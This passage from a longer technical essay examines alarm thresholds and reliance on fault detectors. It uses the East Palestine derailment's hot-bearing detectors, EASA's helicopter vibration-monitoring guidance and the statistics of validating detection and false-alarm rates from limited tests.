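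The crew would learn of the four lower alerts only if someone called them. A single analyst was responsible for those calls, working a 12-hour shift from home and watching alerts from the whole Norfolk Southern network. The procedures included no step for passing an alert to anyone else if the analyst failed to respond.

### East Palestine

The train had 149 cars and was 9,309 feet long. The bearing that failed was on the 23rd car. Nine detectors between LaCarne and Sebring, Ohio, had measured it at between 21 and 44°F above the air temperature, far below any threshold.

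| Time | Place | Miles before the derailment | Bearing temperature above the air | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 30 | 38°F | No alert |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 19.5 | 103°F | Sudden-rise alert to the desk |
| 8:46 pm | New Waterford | 4.6 | No detector | A security camera filmed the bearing glowing |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 0.3 | 253°F | Stop alarm to the crew and the desk |
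| 8:54 pm | East Palestine | 0 | – | The train derailed |

A security camera at Salem filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing as the detector there measured it at 103°F above air temperature. The bearing's outer surface was still 67°F below the lowest fixed limit for a single bearing. Comparing it with the bearing at the other end of the axle couldn't have helped, because that test required a difference of 115°F, which was possible only if the other bearing was colder than the air. The Federal Railroad Administration, the railway and the manufacturer later tested the detectors at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine and found them working as intended.

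The rule for sudden rises triggered an alert, but the analyst was dealing with stop alarms on three other trains and didn't notice it. Noticing it might not have been enough, because the procedures didn't require an inspection. The agency concluded that the crew might have found the failing bearing if they had been required to stop and look for it, and that having only one analyst on duty may have contributed to the missed alert.

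Suppose a desk receives two urgent alerts an hour at random times and each takes about 15 minutes to handle. One analyst would be busy half the time, so a new alert would have a 50% chance of waiting. With two analysts, the standard queueing formula gives a 10% chance that both are busy. Norfolk Southern's real workload may have been quite different, but a workload that looks manageable on average still leaves a single analyst unavailable for much of a shift.

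The stop alarm at East Palestine came too late to prevent the derailment. The bearing passed the detector at 8:52:45, and the radio warning reached the crew 34 seconds later. The engineer was already slowing for a red signal. About a minute after the warning, the train derailed and its emergency brakes came on.

Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials. Three of those tank cars broke open, and the fire that followed forced about 2,100 residents out of their homes for five days. The agency reported no deaths and 24 minor injuries, all from inhaling fumes.

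### From 200 to 170°F

The NTSB called for more research and for rules on detectors. Industry research favoured a detector every 15 miles, but the investigators wanted further study of spacing. They also noted that railways had received no guidance on when a detector should raise an alarm. Their caution about thresholds makes sense, because a lower alarm temperature helps only if the bearing's outer surface heats up early enough and a detector is there to measure it.

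The industry acted without waiting for that research. On 1 July 2023, the Association of American Railroads lowered the standard threshold for stopping and inspecting a train from 200 to 170°F above air temperature, according to Progressive Railroading's *AAR outlines safety actions taken since East Palestine train derailment* (2024). The six biggest railways also promised to space their detectors an average of 15 miles apart.

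Fortune judged that neither measure would likely have changed the outcome at East Palestine. This is clearly right for the threshold, since the bearing measured 103°F at one detector and 253°F at the next, and no detector measured it in between. Norfolk Southern's rules also already called for an inspection at 170°F, though the alert went only to the desk.

The effect of detector spacing is less clear. New Waterford, where the camera filmed the glowing bearing, is 15 miles beyond Salem. If the temperature rose steadily between Salem and East Palestine, a detector at New Waterford would have measured about 220°F, eight minutes before the derailment. But an average spacing of 15 miles doesn't guarantee a detector in any particular place. Based on their mileposts, neighbouring detectors on this train's route were between 11 and 22 miles apart.

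Between Salem and East Palestine the bearing heated by about 7.8°F per mile. A rough calculation of how detector spacing and alarm threshold work together can assume that other bearings heat at the same steady rate and fail at random points between detectors, and that a crew needs two miles to receive the alarm and stop.

| Stop threshold, above the air | Distance from threshold to failure | Chance of an alarm in time, detectors 19 miles apart | Chance of an alarm in time, detectors 15 miles apart |
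|---|---|---|---|
| 200°F | 7 miles | 27% | 34% |
| 170°F | 11 miles | 47% | 60% |
| 120°F | 17 miles | 80% | 100% |

On these assumptions, the lower threshold and closer spacing together raise the chance of a timely alarm from about a quarter to well over half. The real gain could be smaller, because a failing bearing may heat at an increasing rate and so reach every threshold later than the table assumes. The changes matter less for a bearing that warms by only 1°F per mile, since the train will pass several detectors between the first warning and the failure.

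A lower threshold also stops more trains unnecessarily, though Progressive Railroading's account of the change doesn't estimate how many. An older figure gives a rough idea of how often alarms were false before the change. Between 2001 and 2007, the bearing maker Amsted Rail found no defect in nearly 40% of the bearings that railways had removed after a detector flagged them. About 60% of those alarms were therefore real, a far higher share than at point A or B in the invented fleet. The share is presumably lower for bearings between 170 and 200°F, because a lower temperature is weaker evidence of a defect.

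A needless stop can take a long time because someone has to walk to the flagged axle. If the axle is at the far end of a train as long as the one at East Palestine, the walk is 1.8 miles each way, or about 70 minutes in total. Other trains may have to wait behind the stopped train.

A stop can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. Suppose a derailment is as bad as 1,000 needless stops. By the expected-cost rule, the crew should stop if the chance of a derailment is more than about 0.1%. If 1 in 10 of the bearings in the new band were defective, and 1 in 50 of those failed before the next detector, the chance of a derailment would be 0.2%.

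### Inspected and sent on

Stopping the train is useful only if the inspection can lead to the right decision. The Federal Register advisory describes two earlier Norfolk Southern derailments in which crews stopped, found signs of trouble and were told to continue.

In July 2022, detectors logged a series of warnings about one bearing on a train from Chattanooga, Tennessee, to Macon, Georgia. The dispatcher passed the third warning to the crew, who stopped and reported grease sprayed over the car behind, a sign of a leaking bearing. They were told to carry on and watch the next few detectors. The train ran another 75 miles to Macon without a further alert. Workers there moved the car to another train before any mechanic had inspected it. Dispatchers had been told by email that the bearing needed replacing, but could wait for the next switching stop if someone considered it safe to move. About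 15 miles out of Macon, at Warner Robins, a detector measured the bearing at 263°F above the air temperature. The crew said they had no time to react before the train derailed.

The normal detector readings on the way to Macon were much weaker evidence of a healthy bearing than they seemed. Suppose a flagged bearing has a 60% chance of being defective, a defective bearing gives a normal reading 80% of the time, and a healthy one does so 99.9% of the time. Five normal readings in a row would lower the chance of a defect only to about 33%, even without counting the grease. If the defect is in a phase that produces no heat, the readings aren't independent and the chance falls even less.

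In October 2022, a dispatcher warned the crew of a train near Sandusky, Ohio, about a suspect bearing on a towed locomotive. The crew stopped and saw smoke. They asked several times to leave the locomotive behind and requested a mechanical inspector. Two hours later, Norfolk Southern sent an electrician, who reported that the smoke had stopped and the bearing had cooled. A bearing cools when the wheels stop turning, so its temperature after two hours at a standstill was almost no evidence of its condition. The railway then directed the crew to move the train, which derailed 7 miles further on. A tank car leaked molten wax, and about 1,200 residents lost power.

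Two derailments on the Kansas City Southern Railway in 2021 also followed detector warnings, which crews either could not act on in time or were told to continue past. In May 2023, three months after East Palestine, another Norfolk Southern train derailed nine cars at New Castle, Pennsylvania, after a detector raised an alarm. A supplement to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2023-01* (2023), published that June, urged railways to look for steps in their procedures that could fail without anyone noticing. It also recommended giving staff the power to follow safety procedures even when this delays a train.

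Railways have an intermediate response for some hazardous cargoes. Stephens (2023), in *FRA makes safety recommendations for hotbox detector warnings*, describes the industry's practice for "key trains", which include any train with 20 loads of hazardous material or one tank car of a gas that is poisonous to inhale. If a detector reports a defect and the crew can't find it, the train may go no faster than 30 miles an hour until it passes another detector or reaches a terminal for inspection. Over the 19 miles from Salem to East Palestine, the slower speed would add about 15 minutes compared with the 50-mile-an-hour limit. The regulator recommended the same practice for trains carrying any amount of hazardous material.

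### Trends and shared data

A trend rule, which compares a bearing with its own earlier readings, also needs a threshold. The East Palestine bearing measured 21 to 27°F above air temperature at three detectors around Cleveland, 43°F above at Rootstown and 38°F above at Sebring. A rule that flagged the 16°F rise at Rootstown would probably flag a great many healthy bearings. The 65°F rise between Sebring and Salem was much stronger evidence of a fault.

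The second high reading came at East Palestine, which was too late, so only a rule that responded to a single jump in temperature could have given useful warning. Norfolk Southern had attached its weakest response to that alert. It reserved compulsory inspections for bearings that grew hotter over several detectors, which is a sensible way to limit false alarms but works only for bearings that heat slowly.

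In November 2023, the industry adopted a common rule for trends, after its data company, Railinc, compared 150 algorithms that the largest railways used. A shared rule also prevents a bearing from passing the test on one railway and failing it on the next.

Spotting a trend requires earlier readings, which a railway may not have when it receives a car from another. The second supplement to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2023-01*, issued in July 2024, reported that a lack of data sharing was preventing railways from doing this as cars changed hands. The agency recommended that railways share detector data and warn each other about suspect bearings. It also wanted trained staff at monitoring desks at all hours, including cover for analysts' breaks.

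The Federal Railroad Administration suspected that burnt bearings caused five more accidents after its first supplement, and believed that better decisions or better analysis of detector data might have prevented at least three of them. Railways had installed more detectors in recent years, but the overall rate of bearing accidents had stayed about the same. This suggests that more readings alone are not enough, though it doesn't test the 170°F threshold or the new trend rule, since both were recent.

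All of these federal recommendations were voluntary. As of July 2024, the agency had not issued binding standards for the detectors. It was waiting for a committee of railways, suppliers and unions to finish its work on best practice, which could include proposals for new regulations, and expected the committee to finish by the end of that year.

### When a lower threshold is worth having

The value of a milder response, such as an order to slow down, depends on how reliably people carry it out. Suppose again that a derailment is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, and that stopping to inspect prevents 90% of the derailments that would otherwise happen before the next detector. Suppose also that slowing to 30 miles an hour prevents half of them and is a fifth as burdensome as stopping.

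Here *q* is the chance that the bearing will fail before the next detector if the train carries on. Slowing down adds a loss equal to 0.2 stops and reduces the expected loss from failure by 0.5 × 1,000 × *q* stops, so it is worthwhile when *q* is above 0.04%. Stopping instead adds another 0.8 stops and reduces the expected loss by another 0.4 × 1,000 × *q*, so it is better than slowing when *q* is above 0.2%.

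If the order to slow down reaches the crew only some of the time, perhaps because the analyst is busy with other trains or a dispatcher overrules it, the benefits and drawbacks of this middle response both shrink. The best threshold for ordering a stop then changes too.

| How often the crew receives the order to slow down | Slow down if the chance of failure is above | Stop if the chance of failure is above |
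|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.04% | 0.20% |
| Half the time | 0.04% | 0.14% |
| Never | – | 0.11% |

A railway that relies on a desk analyst to handle its lower alerts can justify a high stop threshold only if the analyst responds. If nobody does, the railway should set the stop threshold as if it had no lower alerts, which in this example means stopping trains at little more than half the risk. Alternatively, it could send the lower alerts straight to the crew with an instruction to slow down. That would interrupt the crew more often, so the railway would have to include the demand on their attention when weighing the harm of each false alarm.

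## Helicopter vibration monitoring and what regulators ask for

US railways chose their own alarm thresholds because no federal rule set them. In Europe, a certification rule, CS 29.1465, covers vibration monitoring on large helicopters. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rewrote the guidance on this rule in 2024. The more a helicopter's safety depends on the monitor, the more proof its manufacturer now has to supply.

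EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2022-03* (2022), the draft of the new guidance, explains why helicopters need vibration monitors. The rotors and the gearboxes and shafts that drive them can contain more than a hundred critical parts, and the failure of any one can be catastrophic. Traditional inspections gave no reliable early warning of some failures, including fatigue cracks, so engineers developed vibration monitoring after a high accident rate in the 1970s and 1980s.

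### From vibration to a maintenance decision

The final guidance in EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) describes the usual process. Sensors record vibration while the helicopter flies steadily, because changes in speed or load would alter the signal. For a gear, the system averages the signal over many turns of the shaft, which cancels vibration from other parts. For a bearing, it keeps one band of frequencies and measures how the strength of that band rises and falls. Each calculation produces an indicator, a single number for one component and one type of failure.

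A ground computer usually compares the indicators with thresholds, which can be the same for the whole fleet or derived from one helicopter's own readings. Other rules detect a rising trend or a sudden jump, or combine several indicators into one measure of how unusual the readings are.

EASA calls the system's own signal an "alert". It becomes an "alarm" only if further checks indicate that the part needs maintenance. A false alert is dismissed after these checks, and a false alarm sends mechanics to a part that turns out not to need work.

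The guidance suggests three levels of priority, which manufacturers may adapt:

| Priority | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Red | Verify the alert and correct the problem before the next flight |
| Amber | Verify the alert, then investigate or repair within a set time; flights may continue meanwhile |
| Advisory | Use the information to plan maintenance |

Manufacturers must supply instructions for handling every alert. They also set a maximum interval between data reviews, and operators must act on any alert within that interval. Norfolk Southern's alert for a sudden temperature rise had no such time limit.

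### Thresholds without recorded faults

Gearbox failures are so rare that engineers may have thousands of healthy readings for a part and none from a damaged one. They can still choose a threshold from the healthy readings alone. For example, if the readings follow a bell curve and engineers want a healthy part to exceed the threshold once in a million readings, the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the healthy average.

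As in the orbital data centre, the large number of tests calls for a strict limit on the false-alarm rate for each one. With 300 indicators, each calculated once per flight hour, a rate of 1 in 1,000 per reading would produce a false alert about every three flight hours, while a rate of 1 in a million would produce one about every 3,300 flight hours.

The method does not estimate how many faults the threshold will catch, which can be very few. For the Black Hawk oil-cooler bearings described earlier, the fitted curves put the one-in-a-million threshold at a bearing energy of about 9.6. Only about 1% of readings from the damaged bearings would exceed that, compared with 86% for a threshold of 7. The stricter threshold works only if the damage keeps growing, and the signal grows with it, long before the part fails. The US Army's trend-detection study had similarly rare false alarms with a much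 lower threshold because it required several high readings.

The one-in-a-million figure is also an extrapolation. Confirming it from data alone would take about 3 million independent healthy readings, or 3 million flight hours for a fleet that records one per hour. If the true spread of the readings is 10% wider than the estimate, false alerts will be about eight times as common as planned.

EASA allows a monitor for offshore flights to be approved without a threshold for a particular part if experience shows that engineers can't set a reliable one without readings from damaged examples. The manufacturer then has to collect the missing data as quickly as possible. It should also check whether parts removed after an alert were damaged, and investigate damaged parts that the monitor should have flagged but didn't.

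### Three levels of reliance

A monitor can add to inspections that are sufficient without it, or the helicopter's safety can depend on it. EASA distinguishes three uses.

| | Supplementary information | Required for offshore flights | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Extra information about parts that other measures already protect | A better chance of finding damage early, on top of other measures | Part of what keeps the helicopter safe to fly |
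| Must it comply with CS 29.1465? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that it detects faults | None under this rule | Reasoned argument, modelling and experience with similar systems | Dedicated tests or equivalent cases from service |
| Existing inspections | All continue | All continue | The monitor may replace some |

The third column covers monitors that are relied on to compensate for a failure that the design alone can't make rare enough, or to gain a maintenance credit, such as permission to inspect a part every 100 flight hours rather than every 10.

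Credit calls for more proof because less frequent inspections catch fewer of the cracks that the monitor misses. Suppose a crack takes 60 flight hours to grow from detectable to fatal, every inspection finds any detectable crack, and 5% of cracks don't affect the vibration indicator. With an inspection every 10 hours, mechanics find all of the cracks that the monitor misses. With one every 100 hours, 40% of those cracks become fatal between inspections, which is 2% of all cracks, even though the monitor works as well as before.

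Manufacturers seeking credit have to show that a detectable stage of damage always comes before the failure and that the operator will have time to find it. The prognostic interval is EASA's term for the shortest time a part can operate safely after damage becomes detectable. EASA normally expects this to be at least three times the maximum interval between data reviews. If staff review the data every 15 flight hours, the part would normally need to last at least 45 hours after the damage becomes detectable.

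### How often the monitor itself may fail

EASA also limits how often a fault in the monitor, such as an unnoticed loss of data, may hide damage until it is too late. The limit depends on how serious the mechanical failure would be and what else protects against it. The guidance works through these cases:

| Result of the mechanical failure | Other protection | Limit on monitor faults that could hide it, per flight hour |
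|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | One independent chance to find the damage | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Two or more independent chances | 1 in 10,000 |
| Catastrophic | Too little to justify a more lenient limit | 1 in 1 billion |
| Catastrophic | Evidence from similar designs that damage begins no more than once in 100,000 flight hours | 1 in 10 million |

The independent chances to detect a fault come from inspections or other sensors that don't use the vibration monitor. The software and electronics must also meet stricter development standards as the consequences become more serious.

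In the draft, a manufacturer could qualify for the more lenient limit on catastrophic failures only if damage began no more than once in 10 million flight hours. According to EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-03* (2024), which collects objections to the draft and the agency's replies, the manufacturer Leonardo called this too conservative. If damage and monitor failure each occur at that rate, their combined probability is 1 in 100 trillion. Leonardo proposed allowing damage once in 100,000 hours, which would still give 1 in a trillion, and EASA agreed.

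That arithmetic leaves out the most likely way to miss a fault, which is that the monitor works but its score stays below the threshold. If damage begins once in 100,000 flight hours, the monitor misses 1% of cases and there is no other protection, a failure occurs once in 10 million flight hours. That is 100 times the usual limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion flight hours. To meet the limit, all the protection together could miss no more than 1 case in 10,000.

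Repeated reviews help if their errors are independent. To miss only 1 case in 10,000, three such reviews would each have to catch the damage about 95% of the time, while six would each have to catch it only 78% of the time. Reviews that repeat the same errors give less protection, which is why an independent inspection is so valuable.

### The detection rate that EASA dropped

The draft required each set of readings from a damaged part to have at least a 90% probability of triggering an alert, and manufacturers had to show this with 95% confidence. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, which submitted joint comments for the main helicopter makers, called the target unrealistic with only five to seven tests. EASA discussed the target again with its working group and replaced it with a qualitative standard.

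The manufacturers' arithmetic was right. If a test can only pass or fail, showing 90% detection with 95% confidence requires 29 successes in a row, because a detector that caught exactly 90% of faults would have a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row. Seven successes out of seven show only that the detection rate is probably above 65%.

Under the final standard, a monitor used for credit should have "very high chances" of raising an alert at each review once the damage is clearly detectable. Manufacturers can aim for an enhanced standard, under which a miss is "extremely unlikely" and the prognostic interval is at least six review intervals long. EASA sets no percentage for either standard.

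Tests show engineers how far the indicator rises above the threshold, as well as whether it crosses it. Suppose the threshold is 5, and readings from damaged gears average 9 with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is then four standard deviations below the average, so almost every reading should exceed it. EASA wants engineers to assume the worst plausible combination of aircraft, assembly and flying conditions, and to add a margin for limited data. If that lowers the average to 7.5 and widens the standard deviation to 1.5, the detection rate falls to about 95%. Estimating the detection rate this way makes better use of seven tests than counting successes, but the estimate depends on the engineers' judgement of the worst case.

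The number of tests depends on the severity of the failure and how difficult it is to predict.

| Result of the failure | Hard to predict, minimum standard | Either hard to predict or minimum standard, not both | Easy to predict, enhanced standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Hazardous | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The numbers apply separately to how the damage grows and how reliably the monitor detects it. If an independent inspection could find the damage by itself, the monitor moves one column to the right. Manufacturers may use existing methods to study how damage grows, and some service cases can replace tests.

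The manufacturers' association wanted between one and five tests for detection, arguing that the proposed numbers would take a great deal of time and money. EASA replied that the numbers were already very low. EASA's position is stronger, because a monitor with a detection rate of 80% would pass a single test four times out of five.

### Targets for false alarms

Airbus Helicopters asked for criteria for an acceptable false-alarm rate, because the draft required only an "adequate" one. EASA agreed to the request. The final guidance expects a rate that doesn't interfere with flying or maintaining the helicopter, and lists reference targets for the period after the monitor enters service:

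| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| False alarms across the fleet | Fewer than 1 per 1,000 flight hours |
| False alarms on any one helicopter | Fewer than 1 per 100 flight hours |
| Alerts that become alarms | More than 1 in 5 |
| Time out of service for alerts that didn't become alarms | Less than 0.1 hours per flight hour |
| Damage to monitored parts that the monitoring identifies | 100% |

Manufacturers can adjust these starting points for each system. The recommended minimum for this period is eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours, during which the first target allows at most four false alarms.

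The third target doesn't measure what share of alarms are real. An alert counts as an alarm once the checks call for maintenance, even if the mechanics then find nothing wrong. Suppose a helicopter has 100 critical parts and each develops damage once in 100,000 flight hours, which gives one real fault per 1,000 hours. If the monitor caught every fault and produced false alarms at the maximum rate, about half of its alarms would be real. If damage were ten times rarer, only 1 alarm in 11 would be real.

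The 100% detection target is also weaker than it looks, because EASA applies it only if damage occurs. If damage to a particular part begins once in 100,000 flight hours, there is about a 5% chance of seeing it in 5,000 hours. EASA also accepts cases where another inspection found the damage, provided the manufacturer explains why the monitor did not detect it.

### Alerts in the cockpit

In December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter had an accident at the West Franklin platform in the North Sea. Investigators recommended that EASA require analysis of vibration data in near real time, with any reading over its limit available to the crew at least before take-off and after landing.

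EASA now describes how a manufacturer could provide such alerts, but doesn't require them. The draft would have required operators to download the data at least every 15 flight hours. Airbus Helicopters objected that this could disrupt flying, and the final version recommends a review every 15 hours as good practice. A helicopter could make several flights in that time with an unread warning in its memory, which the investigators wanted to prevent.

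The agency is more cautious about alerts during flight. It considers it very difficult to show that a vibration monitor is reliable enough to tell a pilot to land immediately, because a forced landing after a false alert could cause an accident. It wants manufacturers to design parts so that failures this urgent are very rare. A cockpit alert may lead to a milder response, such as reducing power, checking other instruments or landing as soon as practicable. The permitted rate of false alerts depends on how dangerous that response would be.

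### Objections over cost and the older US guidance

GPMS International, which makes monitoring systems for helicopters, warned that higher certification costs would lead fewer operators to install monitors. It argued that earlier attempts to earn credit at Sikorsky had cost millions and produced only minimal extensions of the time between overhauls. EASA replied that it had changed only the guidance, not the rule, and that supplementary systems didn't have to follow the guidance.

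GPMS's concern is reasonable. A monitor that misses 20% of faults is still better than no monitor, as long as inspections continue and false alarms are manageable. The stricter standard is necessary only when someone intends to rely on the monitor in place of another safeguard, and EASA's three categories mostly reflect this distinction.

The older US guidance, MG 15, is part of the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 29-2C. It covers the use of health and usage monitoring systems in maintenance, a category that includes both vibration monitors and systems that record how hard a helicopter has worked. EASA's new guidance replaces it for approving vibration monitors in Europe. Manufacturers objected to a statement in the draft that MG 15 was no longer "valid guidance", because US companies had long used it. EASA accepted the point and changed the final text to state only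 that it no longer recognises MG 15 for this purpose.

### Credit for an operator's response

Engineers at process plants also have to judge how much protection a warning provides when a person must act on it. They count the independent layers of protection between a fault and an accident and give each one a risk reduction factor. A factor of 10 means the layer fails no more than once in every ten times it is needed.

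The international standard IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction factor for a protective layer in the ordinary control system to 10. This limit covers alarms on the operator's normal screens. Claiming a higher factor requires equipment that meets the standard's stricter rules for safety systems. The operator must also have a clear instruction, enough time to follow it and an alarm that doesn't depend on whatever caused the fault.

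The invented fleet wouldn't qualify for even a factor of 10 at point A, where the detector and inspector together miss 14.5% of faults, a factor of about 7. To reach 10 with the same inspector, the detector would have to catch 94.7% of faults. Lowering the threshold to about 1.99 would achieve this but raise false alarms from 10 to about 23 a day. The extra work could easily make the inspector less reliable and cancel the gain.

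EASA sets numerical limits for faults in the equipment but not for the staff who review vibration data. The process-industry limit covers the alarm and the operator together, which is safer where a busy person has to notice the warning, as at Norfolk Southern's monitoring desk.

### Advisory in name and in use

The EU's AI Act approaches reliance differently. It defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Being a safety component is one of the conditions that can put an AI system in the Act's high-risk category. The definition doesn't depend on whether the system acts by itself, so the European Commission's draft guidelines can include some systems that only predict maintenance needs.

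For a supplementary vibration monitor, EASA requires the system's documents to state that it provides no safety benefit and to ensure that it does not replace any inspection on which safety depends. GPMS called the no-benefit statement false, because extra vibration data can prompt a repair before a catastrophic failure. EASA rejected the comment and kept the statement.

GPMS is right about the literal meaning, since a monitor that sometimes finds damage inspections miss does make flying safer. But the statement has a practical purpose, because an operator who believes the monitor protects the gearbox may inspect it less carefully. It would be more accurate to write on the label that the monitor might find damage early, but that nobody has shown it to be reliable enough to replace an inspection.

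Manufacturers proposed classifying the failure of a monitor required for offshore flights as having no safety effect. EASA refused because the EU had introduced the requirement to reduce the higher risk of offshore flying, so the monitor's failure could not be treated as irrelevant to safety.

One test of whether people rely on a monitor, whatever its label, is what they do when it breaks. If the operator carries on with the same inspections and flights, the monitor is advisory. If managers ground the helicopter or order extra inspections, they have been relying on it. When a monitor is used for maintenance credit, EASA expects manufacturers to plan for its failure by providing another way to monitor the part or returning to the old procedures.

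Another test is whether inspections still find faults that the detector misses. In the invented fleet, the detector at point A misses about 11 faults in three years. If the crew's daily rounds still catch 60% of faults independently of the detector, they should find six or seven of those 11 before the machines break. If they find none, the crew has almost certainly stopped looking properly, since a crew that still caught 60% would have only about a 1 in 24,000 chance of missing all 11. The detector's threshold would then be too high for the job it is actually doing, however it is labelled.

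## Showing that the error rates hold in service

The invented fleet's error rates are exact because the example defines them. A real detector's rates come from a limited number of tests, so any quoted operating point is an estimate. For example, a detector with a true detection rate of only 61% would still catch at least 9 out of 10 faults in about one trial in twenty. Anyone who plans to drop an inspection or let the detector stop a machine therefore needs to know the confidence bounds, which show how low the detection rate and how high the false-alarm rate could plausibly be.

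### How many tests are enough

The arithmetic is simplest for a test without errors. If a detector catches each fault with probability *R*, independently of the others, it catches *n* in a row with probability *R* to the power *n*. That is why the 90% detection target that EASA dropped would have taken 29 successes in a row. A detector below 90% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. For any confidence level *C*, the number of tests is

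*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up.

The formula also works for false alarms if *R* is the share of healthy decisions that raise no alarm.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of at least 90% | 29 faults | 46 faults |
| Detection rate of at least 95% | 59 faults | 93 faults |
| Detection rate of at least 99% | 299 faults | 473 faults |
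| False-alarm rate of at most 1% | 299 healthy decisions | 473 healthy decisions |
| False-alarm rate of at most 0.01% | about 30,000 healthy decisions | about 47,400 healthy decisions |

For small error rates, the number of error-free tests is close to 3 divided by the rate.

The aerospace industry uses the 29-out-of-29 test to qualify inspectors who look for cracks, according to *Data Points*, published by the standards organisation ASTM. NASA guidance on smaller tests also recommends a 1% limit, at 95% confidence, on how often an inspector reports a crack that isn't there. The US Army accepts 90% confidence for its helicopter monitors, which requires testing 22 faulty parts with no errors, or 38 with one error (Prinzinger and Rickmeyer, 2016, *Summary of U.S. Army Seeded Fault Tests for Helicopter Bearings*).

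A good detector that catches 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of passing a test that requires it to catch 29 in a row. Developers may be tempted to discard a failed series and start again, but a detector that catches only 90% would pass at least one of five attempts 21% of the time. Engineers should therefore fix the number of tests in advance and report every series.

False-alarm rates are much quicker to establish than detection rates. The invented fleet produces 30,000 healthy machine-days in a month but takes nearly ten months to produce 29 faults. If damage to a helicopter gear begins once in 100,000 flight hours, collecting 29 examples takes about 2.9 million flight hours.

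### Readings that repeat each other

These numbers assume independent results. A month of daily readings from 1,000 machines gives 30,000 readings from only 1,000 sensors, and a sensor that reads slightly high today will probably do so tomorrow. The usual correction divides the number of readings by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of readings per machine and *ρ* is the correlation between two readings from the same machine. With 30 readings each and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 readings are worth about 7,700 independent ones. A month without a false alarm would then show a rate below about 0.04%, four times the intended limit.

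Overlapping readings provide even less evidence. Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Detection under Uncertainty*, tested a fault detector on a simulated wind farm with seven floating turbines. At each step, the detector compared 50 overlapping windows of data that started at different times and ended at the same moment. They estimated that the 50 windows amounted to only 1.2 to 1.9 independent tests. The detector made 80 decisions a second, but measurements came only 10 times a second and the software filled in the values between them. The longest window therefore contained about six real measurements.

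Repeated readings of one fault have the same problem. The detection rates for the Black Hawk oil-cooler bearings came from eight months of readings but only two damaged bearings. Catching two faults out of two shows only that the detection rate is probably above 22%.

### Records from service

Faults in service are the most realistic evidence, but records of them are often poor. Prinzinger and Rickmeyer describe the form that Army mechanics fill in when they remove a part. It offers many failure codes, and a mechanic in a hurry may choose whichever is convenient. Mechanics also can't open most gearboxes in the field, so if a sensor detects metal chips in the oil, the form may record only the warning and not the part that was breaking up.

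The Army gets better evidence by taking parts apart. Engineers rate each part on a colour scale from green, for a sound part, to red, for one that needs immediate replacement. Finding enough red parts is difficult. For the bearing in the swashplate, which passes the pilot's controls to the main rotor, the Army had three red examples and wanted 22 for each type of failure. Ten of the missing 19 were to come from a test stand. Prinzinger and Rickmeyer estimate that getting the other nine from the fleet would take about two and a half years, or six if each indicator could detect only one type of failure. They assume that 14% of dismantled bearings are red, although three of the 14 examined so far (21%) were. At 21%, the wait would be about a third shorter.

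### Parts damaged on purpose

Engineers can speed this up with seeded faults, which means deliberately damaging a part and running it on a test stand. The Army did this with hanger bearings, which support the shaft that drives the tail rotor.

| Damage before the final test | Bearings | Hours on the final test stand | Alerts | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut grease seal | 3 | 494 to 717 | None | Green |
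| Too little grease | 2 | 1,501 | Occasional | Green |
| Heat-damaged grease and salt water | 1 | 1,501 | Marginal | Green |
| Fine sand | 1 | 302 | 63 in 2,298 readings | Green |
| Small pit machined in the bearing | 1 | 899 | None | Green |
| Salt water | 2 | 355 | Hundreds | Red |
| None, taken from an aircraft | 1 | 900 | None | Green |

Only two of the ten damaged bearings reached red. The other eight can't count as missed faults, because they were still in good condition at the end of the tests. The bearings lasted so well that the Army's engineers recommended raising their replacement age from 2,750 to 3,250 flight hours, with or without a monitor.

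The same kind of damage can also produce different results. Two swashplate bearings ran with only a thin film of grease. One lasted more than 700 hours without trouble, while the other overheated after about 200. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* adds that artificial defects may not match natural ones, and that engineers can create only the types they already know about.

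Davison and Drummond's *Application of Cost Matrices and Cost Curves to Enhance Diagnostic Health Management*, a paper on gas-turbine engines, warns that most implanted-fault tests run in a test cell at sea level and use a mix of faults unlike the one in service. Engineers can partly correct for the mix by calculating a detection rate for each type of fault and weighting each rate by how common that type is in service.

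Small samples also distort confidence bounds calculated by the common method of repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results. If the test contains no example of an error, none of the new samples will either, so the calculation gives that error a probability of zero. In an invented example with five faults of each type, Davison and Drummond found that this put the confidence range in the wrong place altogether. Adding a small fraction of a case to every possible outcome, even those that never occurred, fixed the problem.

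### Simulated and injected faults

Engineers can simulate as many faults as they want, but even a large simulated test may provide little evidence about a detector's error rates. Martín Gómez and colleagues report detailed results for one 15-minute run at an average wind speed of 13 metres per second. The detector had a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% and caught six of nine faults. Even if the simulation is perfect, catching six of nine is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 90%. They report no detection rates for the benchmark's nine other wind conditions.

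All three missed faults were sensors that read 5% or 10% too high. The threshold was very cautious, about 35 standard deviations above the healthy average. Martín Gómez and colleagues chose it with a formula that holds for any distribution of scores if the true average and spread are known, then used the highest value from the seven turbines. If healthy scores followed a bell curve, essentially none would reach that threshold. The false alarms that did occur presumably came from spikes or after-effects of the faults, which is a good reason to measure false-alarm rates instead of calculating them from the curve. The researchers advise against using the detector on its own for safety-critical work.

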